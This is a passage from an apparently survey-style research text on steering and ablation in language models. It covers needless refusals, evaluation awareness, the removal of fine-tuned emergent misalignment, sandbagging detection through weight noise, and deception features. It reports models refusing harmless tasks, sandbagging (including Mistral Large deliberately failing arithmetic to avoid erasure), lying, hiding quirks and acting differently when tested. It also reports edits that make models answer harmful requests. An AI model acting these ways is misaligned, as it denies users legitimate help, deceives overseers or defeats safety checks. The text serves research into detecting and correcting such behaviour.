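The weak results on OKTest fit a later finding that needless refusals do not share a single direction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The direction for needless refusals varied from task to task and overlapped only partly with the general refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.41.

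Projecting out the general direction reduced needless refusals from 55% to 25%, but it reduced proper ones even more, from 65% to 20%. Steering adapted to each task did better, eliminating needless refusals and leaving proper ones at 30%, though the model still lost over half of its proper refusals. The experiment was small, with 48 needless refusals from two tasks, and Maskey and colleagues ran it once. They removed the general direction $r$, not the adjusted vector $w'$, so their results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues.

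The amount of overlap also depends on the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* projected out a direction for needless refusals without first making it perpendicular to the one for proper refusals. Gemma 2 9B then answered 4.0% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, Llama 3 8B answered 32.9% and Qwen-7B-Chat answered 73.5%. The paper also tested adding 11 different directions, including ones for hate speech and for questions too incomplete to answer. With nearly all of them, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together until the models refused almost everything, a criterion shift. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals.

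Several newer methods reduce needless refusals without removing anything. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model refuses a harmless question, its candidates for the next token still include words that would begin a helpful answer. The paper's method compares the model's probabilities with and without an instruction to be extremely cautious, and uses the difference to adjust the probability of refusing. Averaged over five datasets, it cut refusals of harmless requests that look malicious by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious requests by 0.13%. Other methods act during training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* adds harmless examples that match the cues a model has learned to refuse, and *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) changes how much weight malicious examples get.

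Better training may also leave fewer needless refusals to fix. Llama 3 8B, the newest model in Wang and colleagues' table, answered 96% of OKTest prompts before any edit. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested other fixes, such as rephrasing the user's question, on four Llama models. The most effective fixes often made the models answer more unsafe prompts too, but this side effect was milder in Llama 3.1 8B than in older models.

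### Refusing and not knowing

A model may also decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge, which researchers call abstention. If refusal and abstention share a direction, an edit that makes a model say "I don't know" less often could also make it less safe.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, built an abstention direction entirely from harmless questions that asked about facts missing from a text, posed unsolvable mathematics problems or rested on false premises. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 in three models. They also asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Adding the abstention direction produced a denial that there was any record of such a person, while adding the refusal direction produced a reply that the model couldn't provide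 information on that.

Lim and colleagues then subtracted the abstention direction and gave each model 100 harmful requests. They repeated this with a version of the direction made perpendicular to refusal, as Wang and colleagues had done with $w'$, and with a random direction of the same size. These are the percentages of requests that the models answered:

| Model | Intact | Abstention subtracted | Perpendicular version subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
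|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 88 | 87 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1 | 72 | 40 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 | 100 | 42 | 9 |

Subtracting a direction built without any harmful prompts made all three models answer most harmful prompts. Subtracting a random direction had little effect, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain this, although Lim and colleagues tried only one random direction per model. Making the direction perpendicular to refusal helped in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama, so this adjustment doesn't reliably preserve safety. It may have worked better for Wang and colleagues because they projected their vector out, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push a model past neutral and towards answering everything.

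The random control matters more for abstention itself. On unanswerable questions, subtracting the abstention direction reduced abstention from 100% to between 10% and 22%, and subtracting a random direction reduced it to between 58% and 80%. Much of the drop is therefore specific to the abstention direction, but not all of it. Abstention started at 100% because Lim and colleagues kept only questions on which the intact model had abstained, so any disturbance could only lower it.

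The direction may represent withholding an answer in general, rather than not knowing one, which would help explain why subtracting it weakens refusal. Adding it raised abstention on conversational openers from 8–14% to 64–90%. For example, Llama's reply to "Hey man, what's up?" was that there was no prior conversation or context.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used more closely matched prompts. For missing knowledge, it paired "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about an invented novel. It used similar pairs for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, the missing-knowledge direction had a cosine of 0.19 with the harm direction and 0.16 with the ambiguity direction, and the harm and ambiguity directions had a cosine of 0.09 with each other. These cosines are lower than Lim and colleagues' figures,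 perhaps because matched prompts remove irrelevant differences in topic and style. But the two papers used different models, and Itai and colleagues compared directions from different layers, which could also lower the cosine.

Although the directions overlapped only slightly, subtracting one could also change the behaviour linked to another. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on questions about invented things but barely changed its refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting the direction for missing knowledge or the one for harm affected responses to all three kinds of question. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked who played an invented character in a film. The intact model expressed uncertainty, but with the refusal direction subtracted, it made up an actress, as Gao and colleagues' account of over-compliance would predict. Subtracting random directions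 produced no clear change, though Itai and colleagues ran that control only once.

A low cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence that they work independently. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed refusal vectors in three ways and traced which connections in the model carried each vector's effect. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by about 90%. Later layers can evidently turn quite different vectors into the same behaviour.

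### Awareness of being tested

Overlap with refusal also complicates research on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes write things like "This appears to be a test." If a model refuses harmful requests mainly because it believes it is being tested, its safety scores will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers have steered models towards or away from this belief, and refusals rose or fell accordingly.

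Although the model's belief that it is being tested and its refusals change together, the belief may not cause the refusals. Suppose the steering vector has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction. Subtracting the vector directly lowers the refusal component by 3, so refusals could fall even if the belief had no influence on them. To test whether the belief matters, researchers have to change it while holding the refusal component fixed.

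Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity elsewhere in the same reasoning. They then took the neurons that differed most and held each at its average activity outside those sentences. Before this change, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned being tested, depending on the model and benchmark. With 5,000 neurons held, at most 1.4% did. Doing the same to 5,000 random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

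Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, the model Feng and colleagues studied most closely. They tested whether this happened because the model no longer wrote about being tested, using only questions on which it never did so, with or without the edit. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Some of the neurons seem to contribute both to writing about being tested and to refusing. One promotes the words "probe", "test" and "careful", and another promotes "refuse" and "avoid".

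They next repeated the edit while protecting refusal. Of the change that the edit makes to each feed-forward layer's output, they kept only the part perpendicular to the refusal direction. The model still almost never mentioned being tested, but about half of the lost refusals came back. Comparing the two edits with the intact model let Feng and colleagues divide up the fall in refusals:

- 48 to 57% came from the neurons' direct effect on the refusal direction.
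- 4 to 10% came from responses in which the intact model had mentioned a test, and this share could be zero.
- The remaining 39 to 47% came from other internal changes, which may include a belief about testing that the model doesn't write down.

So about half of the effect that looked like a response to being tested was probably a side effect of the edit. The direct share could be larger, because $r$ may not capture everything in the model that produces refusals. The model may still refuse more when it believes it is being tested, since a belief it doesn't write down could account for much of the remaining share. This breakdown covers only one model.

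### Who benefits from fewer refusals

Whether fewer refusals are an improvement depends on whom you ask. Wang and colleagues could weaken their adjustment by subtracting only a fraction $\lambda$ of the overlap between $w$ and $r$. They asked Llama 2 7B how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. With $\lambda = 1$ it refused, with $\lambda = 0.8$ it responded but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and with $\lambda = 0.6$ it just gave the steps. Lowering $\lambda$ also made the model answer more harmful requests, so the cook would prefer a lower value than someone whom a harmful answer could hurt.

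Accuracy hides this conflict because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. Suppose a service receives 1,000 lookalikes and 100 harmful requests, and its operator removes the general refusal direction with the results that Maskey and colleagues measured. The model would answer 300 more lookalikes and 45 more harmful requests. Its accuracy would rise by 23 points, because it would make 255 more correct decisions out of 1,100, but it would refuse only 20 of the 100 harmful requests. A good $d'$ can also hide poor protection. When the unadjusted vector $w$ was removed, Llama 2 7B refused none of the lookalikes, so it discriminated well, but it also failed to refuse 46.1% of the harmful requests.

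Refusing more can raise a model's score on tests where cautious answers score well, such as TruthfulQA. When Wang and colleagues added the vector for proper refusals to Llama 2 7B and removed the one for needless refusals, its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6, but its scores for general ability fell.

Maskey and colleagues recommend limiting such edits to tasks that a developer has already identified as harmless. A translation service could then translate a violent novel without changing how the model answers direct requests for help with violence. The limit protects other people only if the service recognises the task correctly. Someone could present a harmful request as a harmless task, so Maskey and colleagues did not count rephrasing as harmless.

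## Subtracting traits that fine-tuning put in

Developers train refusal alongside many other behaviours, so it is hard to say exactly what removing a refusal direction should restore. The target is clearer when researchers fine-tune a well-behaved model on a small dataset to give it a bad trait and then try to remove that trait, because they know what caused it and can compare the result with the original model. Marks and colleagues had the same advantage with their biased classifier, but the models in this section write text, and the trait can appear in text on any subject.

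Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for the same insecure code for a security course. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice can also cause emergent misalignment.

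Researchers usually measure the trait by having another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps nonsense from counting as misaligned, but it also lets an intervention lower the misalignment rate by making the model write nonsense. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, Qwen3.5-27B's misalignment score fell at high steering strengths because its text had become incoherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for the same answers also shift substantially with a different judge or threshold. Rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

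### One direction or several

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made the best case for a single removable direction for misalignment. They found it in versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on different bad datasets, using a difference in average activations, much as others had done for refusal. In Nadaf's account, projecting the direction out at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and projecting it out at one layer cut them to 4%. Projecting out the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models fine-tuned on other data. Directions extracted from the different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in nearly every layer.

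All of those models started from the same original, and the datasets were similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested less similar datasets. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Li and colleagues attribute much of this difference to format. The advice datasets all consist of questions from people seeking advice, and most of the test questions look like that too. When they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the directions from the two versions had a cosine of only 0.46 in Qwen2.5-32B.

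Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the directions obtained by training Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. After they corrected for this, directions from different datasets had cosines of 0.03 to 0.27, while directions from repeated training on the same dataset had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

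The table shows the effect of removing a direction from an already misaligned model. The Olmo and Qwen2.5-32B models had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

| Experiment | Direction removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | Model's own, every layer | 17 → 0.25 |
| Li and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 32B | Model's own | 4.48 → 1.30 |
| Li and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 32B | From the insecure-code model | 4.48 → 15.28 |
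| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5-32B | Model's own, some layers | 21.4 → 9.8 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5-32B | Model's own, every layer | 21.4 → 3.1 |

In all three models, removing the model's own direction greatly reduced the trait. Drake and Eberstadt also removed a random direction, which left the rate near 22%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain their result. But when they removed the model's own direction at every layer, the answers became less coherent, so the 9.8% figure is the fairer measure of success.

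Removing directions taken from other datasets is much less reliable. Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment in Olmo and also failed to reduce it in Drake and Eberstadt's model. It is strange that removing a direction almost perpendicular to Olmo's own did so much harm, and without a random direction as a control, it is unclear whether the insecure-code direction was responsible. The result still rules out a universal misalignment direction that developers could extract once and delete from any model.

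Different misalignment directions may still come partly from the same attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked heads by their contribution to each fine-tuned model's misalignment direction, and three of the top five were the same in every model.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the trait with a sparse autoencoder instead. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text, so its features describe what the model had learned before this fine-tuning.

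Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 features, out of the autoencoder's 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They added each one to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting these ten from the misaligned models reduced misalignment. This is a reasonable test because they had selected the features for causing misalignment in the original model, not for reducing it in the misaligned ones. However, they used the same 44 prompts for both steps.

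The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. In their experiments, the rise in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because those characters make bad answers more likely. The model then behaves like those characters on other subjects too.

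The other nine features include several for sarcasm, and their effects differ. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while adding a feature for satire produced factual errors. Subtracting a single feature could therefore fix the behaviour one test measures but leave another problem in place.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Steering with individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and it returned misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment.

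### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues had to create a misaligned model before they could find its features. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, developed a method that needs only a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, hallucination or evil, to find a "persona vector" $v$ for it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this vector as a difference in average activations, like the refusal direction, taken from the layer where adding it changes behaviour most. For evil, one average comes from the model when it is instructed to be evil, and the other from the same model when it is instructed to be kind.

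Subtracting $v$ while a fine-tuned model writes weakens the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that strong subtraction also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They got better results by adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, a method they call preventative steering.

It may seem odd that pushing a model towards a trait would protect it. Suppose that fitting the training data requires an activation to extend 5 units along $v$, and the model starts at 0. If $s$ is the amount that researchers add and $w$ is the amount that the weights learn to supply, then training ends when

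$$w + s = 5$$

With no steering, $w$ becomes 5 and the model acquires the trait. With $s = 5$, the steered model already fits the data, so the weights learn nothing along $v$, and the trait disappears when the researchers remove the vector. Subtracting the vector during training should do the opposite. With $s = -5$, $w$ has to become 10 to fit the data, and the model ends up worse than with no steering.

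Drake and Eberstadt observed this reversal. They subtracted a misalignment direction while fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, then tested the models without the subtraction. Averaged over three training runs each, misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.2% to 28.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. Subtracting random directions of the same size lowered the rate to between 15.5% and 19.4% in the smaller model and to an average of 12.0% in the larger one. The rise was therefore specific to the misalignment direction. The equation simplifies real training, but it fits both results.

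A vector that can cause a trait may still be ineffective at removing it. Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector with Chen, Arditi and colleagues' method, without using any misaligned model. Adding it to ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made 11.5% of the model's answers misaligned. But when they projected it out of the model trained on bad medical advice, 27.3% of answers were still misaligned. Projecting out that model's own direction in the same experiment reduced the rate to 10.1%.

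Nadaf found a milder version of the same gap in Qwen2.5-14B. He had the original model read identical answers after two instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and took the four main directions in which its activations differed. Adding these directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, but removing them from a misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. Soligo and colleagues removed much more from the same base model with a single direction at a single layer, although they used different questions and judges. They probably did better because they took their direction from a model that already had the trait. Instructions to act badly seem to produce only part of the change that fine-tuning does.

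Results are also partial in a larger model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty, with a vector from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. It also raised the model's score on an honesty test well above the original model's. The misalignment evidently involves more than dishonesty, since steering removed only about half of it.

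### Removing directions while the model trains

Projection can also prevent a model from learning a trait during fine-tuning. In concept ablation fine-tuning, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a model normally and compare its activations with the original's to find candidate directions, using either a sparse autoencoder or the main directions of variation. A person judges which of these directions are irrelevant to the intended task. They then restart from the original model and project those directions out at every step of training. The finished model runs without the projection.

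This avoids the problem with subtraction. Projection sets the component along $v$ to zero whatever value the weights produce, so increasing it can't reduce the training loss, and the model has to fit the data some other way. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. The human judgement matters here, as it did when Marks and colleagues chose gender features. Nadaf notes that projecting out the main directions without human judgement also prevented misalignment, but stopped the model from learning the intended task.

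The intended task in these experiments is usually undesirable, such as writing insecure code, and stands in for a legitimate skill that a developer wants to teach without side effects. Drake and Eberstadt tried the method with one misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Of the model's coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned most of the coding habit, and 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random direction.

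Nadaf's effect is larger but harder to interpret. Projecting out his four-direction subspace during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. However, the model also completely stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The projection may have removed a tendency towards misalignment, or it may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations, and he measured the model's fluency but not its general ability.

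Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a projection. They identified 20 autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reverse misalignment. For features that promote the trait, they added to the training loss

$$\lambda \sum_k \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}})^2$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. This costs nothing unless training raises a feature above its strength in the original model. (For features that oppose the trait, the penalty applies to decreases.) With a large $\lambda$, misalignment fell from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one gave a similar reduction with almost no loss of coherence. Features found with financial advice also worked for six other kinds of bad data.

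When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so changes in those layers don't fully explain it. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could now steer the trait. Penalising both sets together kept misalignment lower. Chen, Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that when they penalised movement along a persona vector, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. So the trait may lie mostly along a few directions after brief training only because those are the easiest to use, and continued training under a penalty can make the model use others.

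### A little corrective training

More fine-tuning is a simple alternative to these methods. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues also found that including 100 harmless examples in the training data worked as well as their own method. Where a developer can change the training data, removing directions offers little advantage.

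Corrective training can leave some of the trait behind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. About 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.41% when a system prompt asked it to write each answer as a piece of Python text, which resembles the insecure-code training. That rate is low, and the corrective training had clearly helped, but GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no such answers.

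The same coding prompt produced far more misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad data from the start of training. A model trained on one part insecure code to four parts harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. They did not test models with a direction removed, but those models need the same check, because removing a direction found from answers to ordinary questions could easily leave behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

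How long a correction lasts is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples erased misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. When the answers had matching lengths, models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned.

### A trait the model already had

Fine-tuning seems to have mostly strengthened traits these models already had. OpenAI's persona features came from pretraining text, and Nadaf extracted his subspace before any bad training. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with their features, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

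This makes emergent misalignment an unusually easy case for removal. The bad training is brief and changes one tendency by a large amount, and researchers can find where to look by comparing the model before and after. No such comparison is possible for a bias acquired gradually in pretraining, because there is no otherwise identical model without it. These successes are good evidence that a trait recently amplified by training can lie largely along one removable direction, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of traits the model has had from the beginning.

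The underlying features also have legitimate uses, since a model that understands fiction has to represent villains. In another experiment, Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions shared by several misaligned models. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its score for playing a competent bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With the same constraint on random directions, that score was 9.56.

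## Disturbing a model to recover answers it withholds

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It worries people who assess dangerous capabilities, because a model that hides a skill looks safer than it is. To study it, researchers make a model hide answers they know it can give. They then know what they are trying to recover, just as they know what they are trying to remove when they fine-tune a bad trait into a model. They either tell the model to do badly or fine-tune it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure its real ability with an ordinary prompt in the first case and with the password in the second.

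Other researchers have suppressed part of a model, seen its answers change, and inferred that it had been withholding information, which is much harder to establish than the change in answers.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to recover hidden answers by damaging models at random. They added a random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution:

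$$W' = W + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each trial raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps and ran the benchmark at each step. The improvement ratio, calculated after five trials, is the best score with noise divided by the score without it. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and AI2 tests school science, both with multiple-choice questions. Some of the ratios are listed below.

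| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ordinary model | Underperforming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Instruction | 1.143 | 1.797 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | Instruction | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | Missing password | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Missing password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Planted incentive | 1.075 | 1.515 |

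Tice and colleagues report a significant improvement in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which they told the model to underperform. Their results actually list 21 such combinations, 18 of them with significance tests, and all 21 improved. A single trial on an underperforming model beat the ordinary model's best result 82% of the time. This rate ranged from 61% for Llama 3 8B to 100% for the password-locked Mistral 7B. However, each trial requires running the benchmark about 100 times.

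The best of some 500 scores will usually beat the starting score by luck. The ordinary models went through the same search, and their average ratios never exceeded 1.143. Without this comparison, nobody could tell whether Llama's 1.178 on WMDP was more than luck. The ordinary models' results also show that noise doesn't simply make models better at these tests.

### Why random damage can help

Tice and colleagues suggest that noise disrupts whatever makes a model underperform while leaving its abilities partly intact. The instruction to fail has to override the model's usual answer on every question, and that seems to break more easily than the knowledge does. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which the instruction still works, $F$ the model's accuracy when it works, and $K$ its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

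$$\text{accuracy} = sF + (1-s)K$$

As an invented example, suppose a model scores 80% normally and 20% when told to fail. Some noise lowers its normal accuracy, $K$, from 80% to 70%, but also stops the instruction from working on 60% of questions. Accuracy with the instruction rises to $0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 70 = 50\%$, while accuracy without it falls to 70%. More noise removes the knowledge needed to answer in both cases.

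Some of the gains could come from the model guessing instead of deliberately answering wrongly. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a post on LessWrong, Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of 1,000 WMDP questions correctly when asked to do its best and 15.6% when told to underperform. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Scoring well below that is evidence of knowledge, since a model can't reliably avoid right answers without some idea of what they are. But damage that reduced the model to guessing would also raise its score, by about nine points.

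Some models underperform in a way that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) finds that telling models to underperform can make them favour particular positions in the list of options.

A large improvement ratio therefore proves little on its own. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 could come from a rise from 9% to 93%, or from 2.4% to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. But guessing can't explain the gains on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number. Guessing also doesn't fit the results of a test in which Tice and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to get at most a given percentage of answers right. Noise raised accuracy by more than 10% for every limit they tried below 70%, including limits well above the level of guessing. They also kept the prompts the same length in this test,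 so the gains can't be due to a difference in prompt length between the underperforming and ordinary models.

Tice and colleagues asked Mistral Large to do its best on 30 arithmetic problems, but had it read a planted note warning that if it scored above 5%, developers would not deploy it and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic. The intact model scored 66.6%, while two versions with noise added to their weights got every problem right. In its written reasoning, the intact model often cited the threshold to justify a wrong answer, but the two noisy versions never mentioned it. Deleting a phrase about monitoring from the prompt also restored full performance without changing the weights. The test was small and covered only one model, but it is good evidence that noise recovered answers the model was withholding.

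### When the underperformance is harder to break

Noise did much worse in a later test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which one team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B or similar decoys and a second team tried to find the underperformers. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could train them.

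After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the two models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily. Noise often raised scores even after the password had unlocked the models, when there should have been nothing left to recover. In models that they had merely told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

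One of the two models had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, and this learned behaviour may be harder to disrupt than an instruction in the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested had also learned to imitate weaker models, and adding noise improved them a lot.

Fine-tuning worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both underperforming models. One example can hardly teach a model a subject, so the ability must already have been there. However, some of the ordinary models also improved, so a gain doesn't show that a model was underperforming by design. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help. It cut refusals almost to zero but also lowered scores on most tests, so this kind of withholding seems to be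 separate from refusal.

### Suppressing features labelled as deception

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied Llama 3.3 70B, which had no password that would show what it could really do. They worked with six sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and others about role-play. They suppressed several of these features at once with negative settings, or amplified them with positive ones. Suppressing features this way is not a clean ablation, because a negative setting, like subtracting a steering vector, can push a model further than removing the feature would.

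The model's average truthfulness score on TruthfulQA's 817 questions was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. It scored higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories that Berg and colleagues could compare.

They don't report a score for the unedited model, so we can't tell from the gap whether suppression helped. If the unedited model scored 0.20, suppression more than doubled its truthfulness. If it scored 0.44, suppression made no difference, and if it scored 0.60, both edits made it less truthful. Amplifying features for deception could easily make a model say false things, so it probably accounts for at least part of the gap. A score of 0.44 isn't obviously high, either. The unedited Llama 2 7B, a much smaller and older model, did about as well in Wang and colleagues' refusal experiments, though differences in scoring prevent a direct comparison.

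The feature labels are also uncertain. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game that it could win by lying about its role. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", one of Berg and colleagues' six. The model kept lying whether they turned that feature all the way down or all the way up. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked. These were preliminary trials of a single kind of lie, but they suggest that a feature labelled "deception" need not control whether a model deceives.

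*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing ten features in Qwen 3 4B made every deceptive response non-deceptive, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that removing selected attention heads reduced lying. In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, Llama 3.3 70B had been fine-tuned to hide a quirk, and steering it towards honesty made it reveal the quirk. This is a better test of withholding because the researchers knew what the model was hiding.

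### What TruthfulQA can measure

Even a clear gain over the unedited model would be hard to interpret. On TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claims, so "I have no comment" passes, and a model can score higher just by answering more cautiously.

Researchers often guard against this by scoring informativeness too. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and reports that some competitive steering methods made answers less informative. If an edit raises truthfulness from 60% to 80% but lowers informativeness from 95% to 60%, the product falls from 57% to 48%. But the product doesn't show how many answers are both truthful and informative. If half the answers are truthful and half are informative, the product is 25% whether these are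 the same answers or entirely different ones.

Berg and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response was truthful or deceptive. They gave it only the question and the response, without a list of correct answers. A single truthful-or-deceptive mark can't distinguish what a model knows from how cautiously it answers, and the marks may also have depended on how confident or evasive a response sounded.

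Because the questions target misconceptions, a model could also score well by denying every popular belief. It would correctly deny that reading in dim light ruins your eyesight, but it would also wrongly deny that staring at the sun damages it. A test with few questions about popular beliefs that are true would reward this criterion shift. The repeated score of 56.2% in the LASER experiments suggests that the multiple-choice versions have shortcuts too.

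TruthfulQA also can't distinguish a model that withholds a correct answer it has learned from one that has learned a misconception, because both give false answers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know what the model answers when nothing in the prompt or its training encourages a false answer.

### Claims of experience

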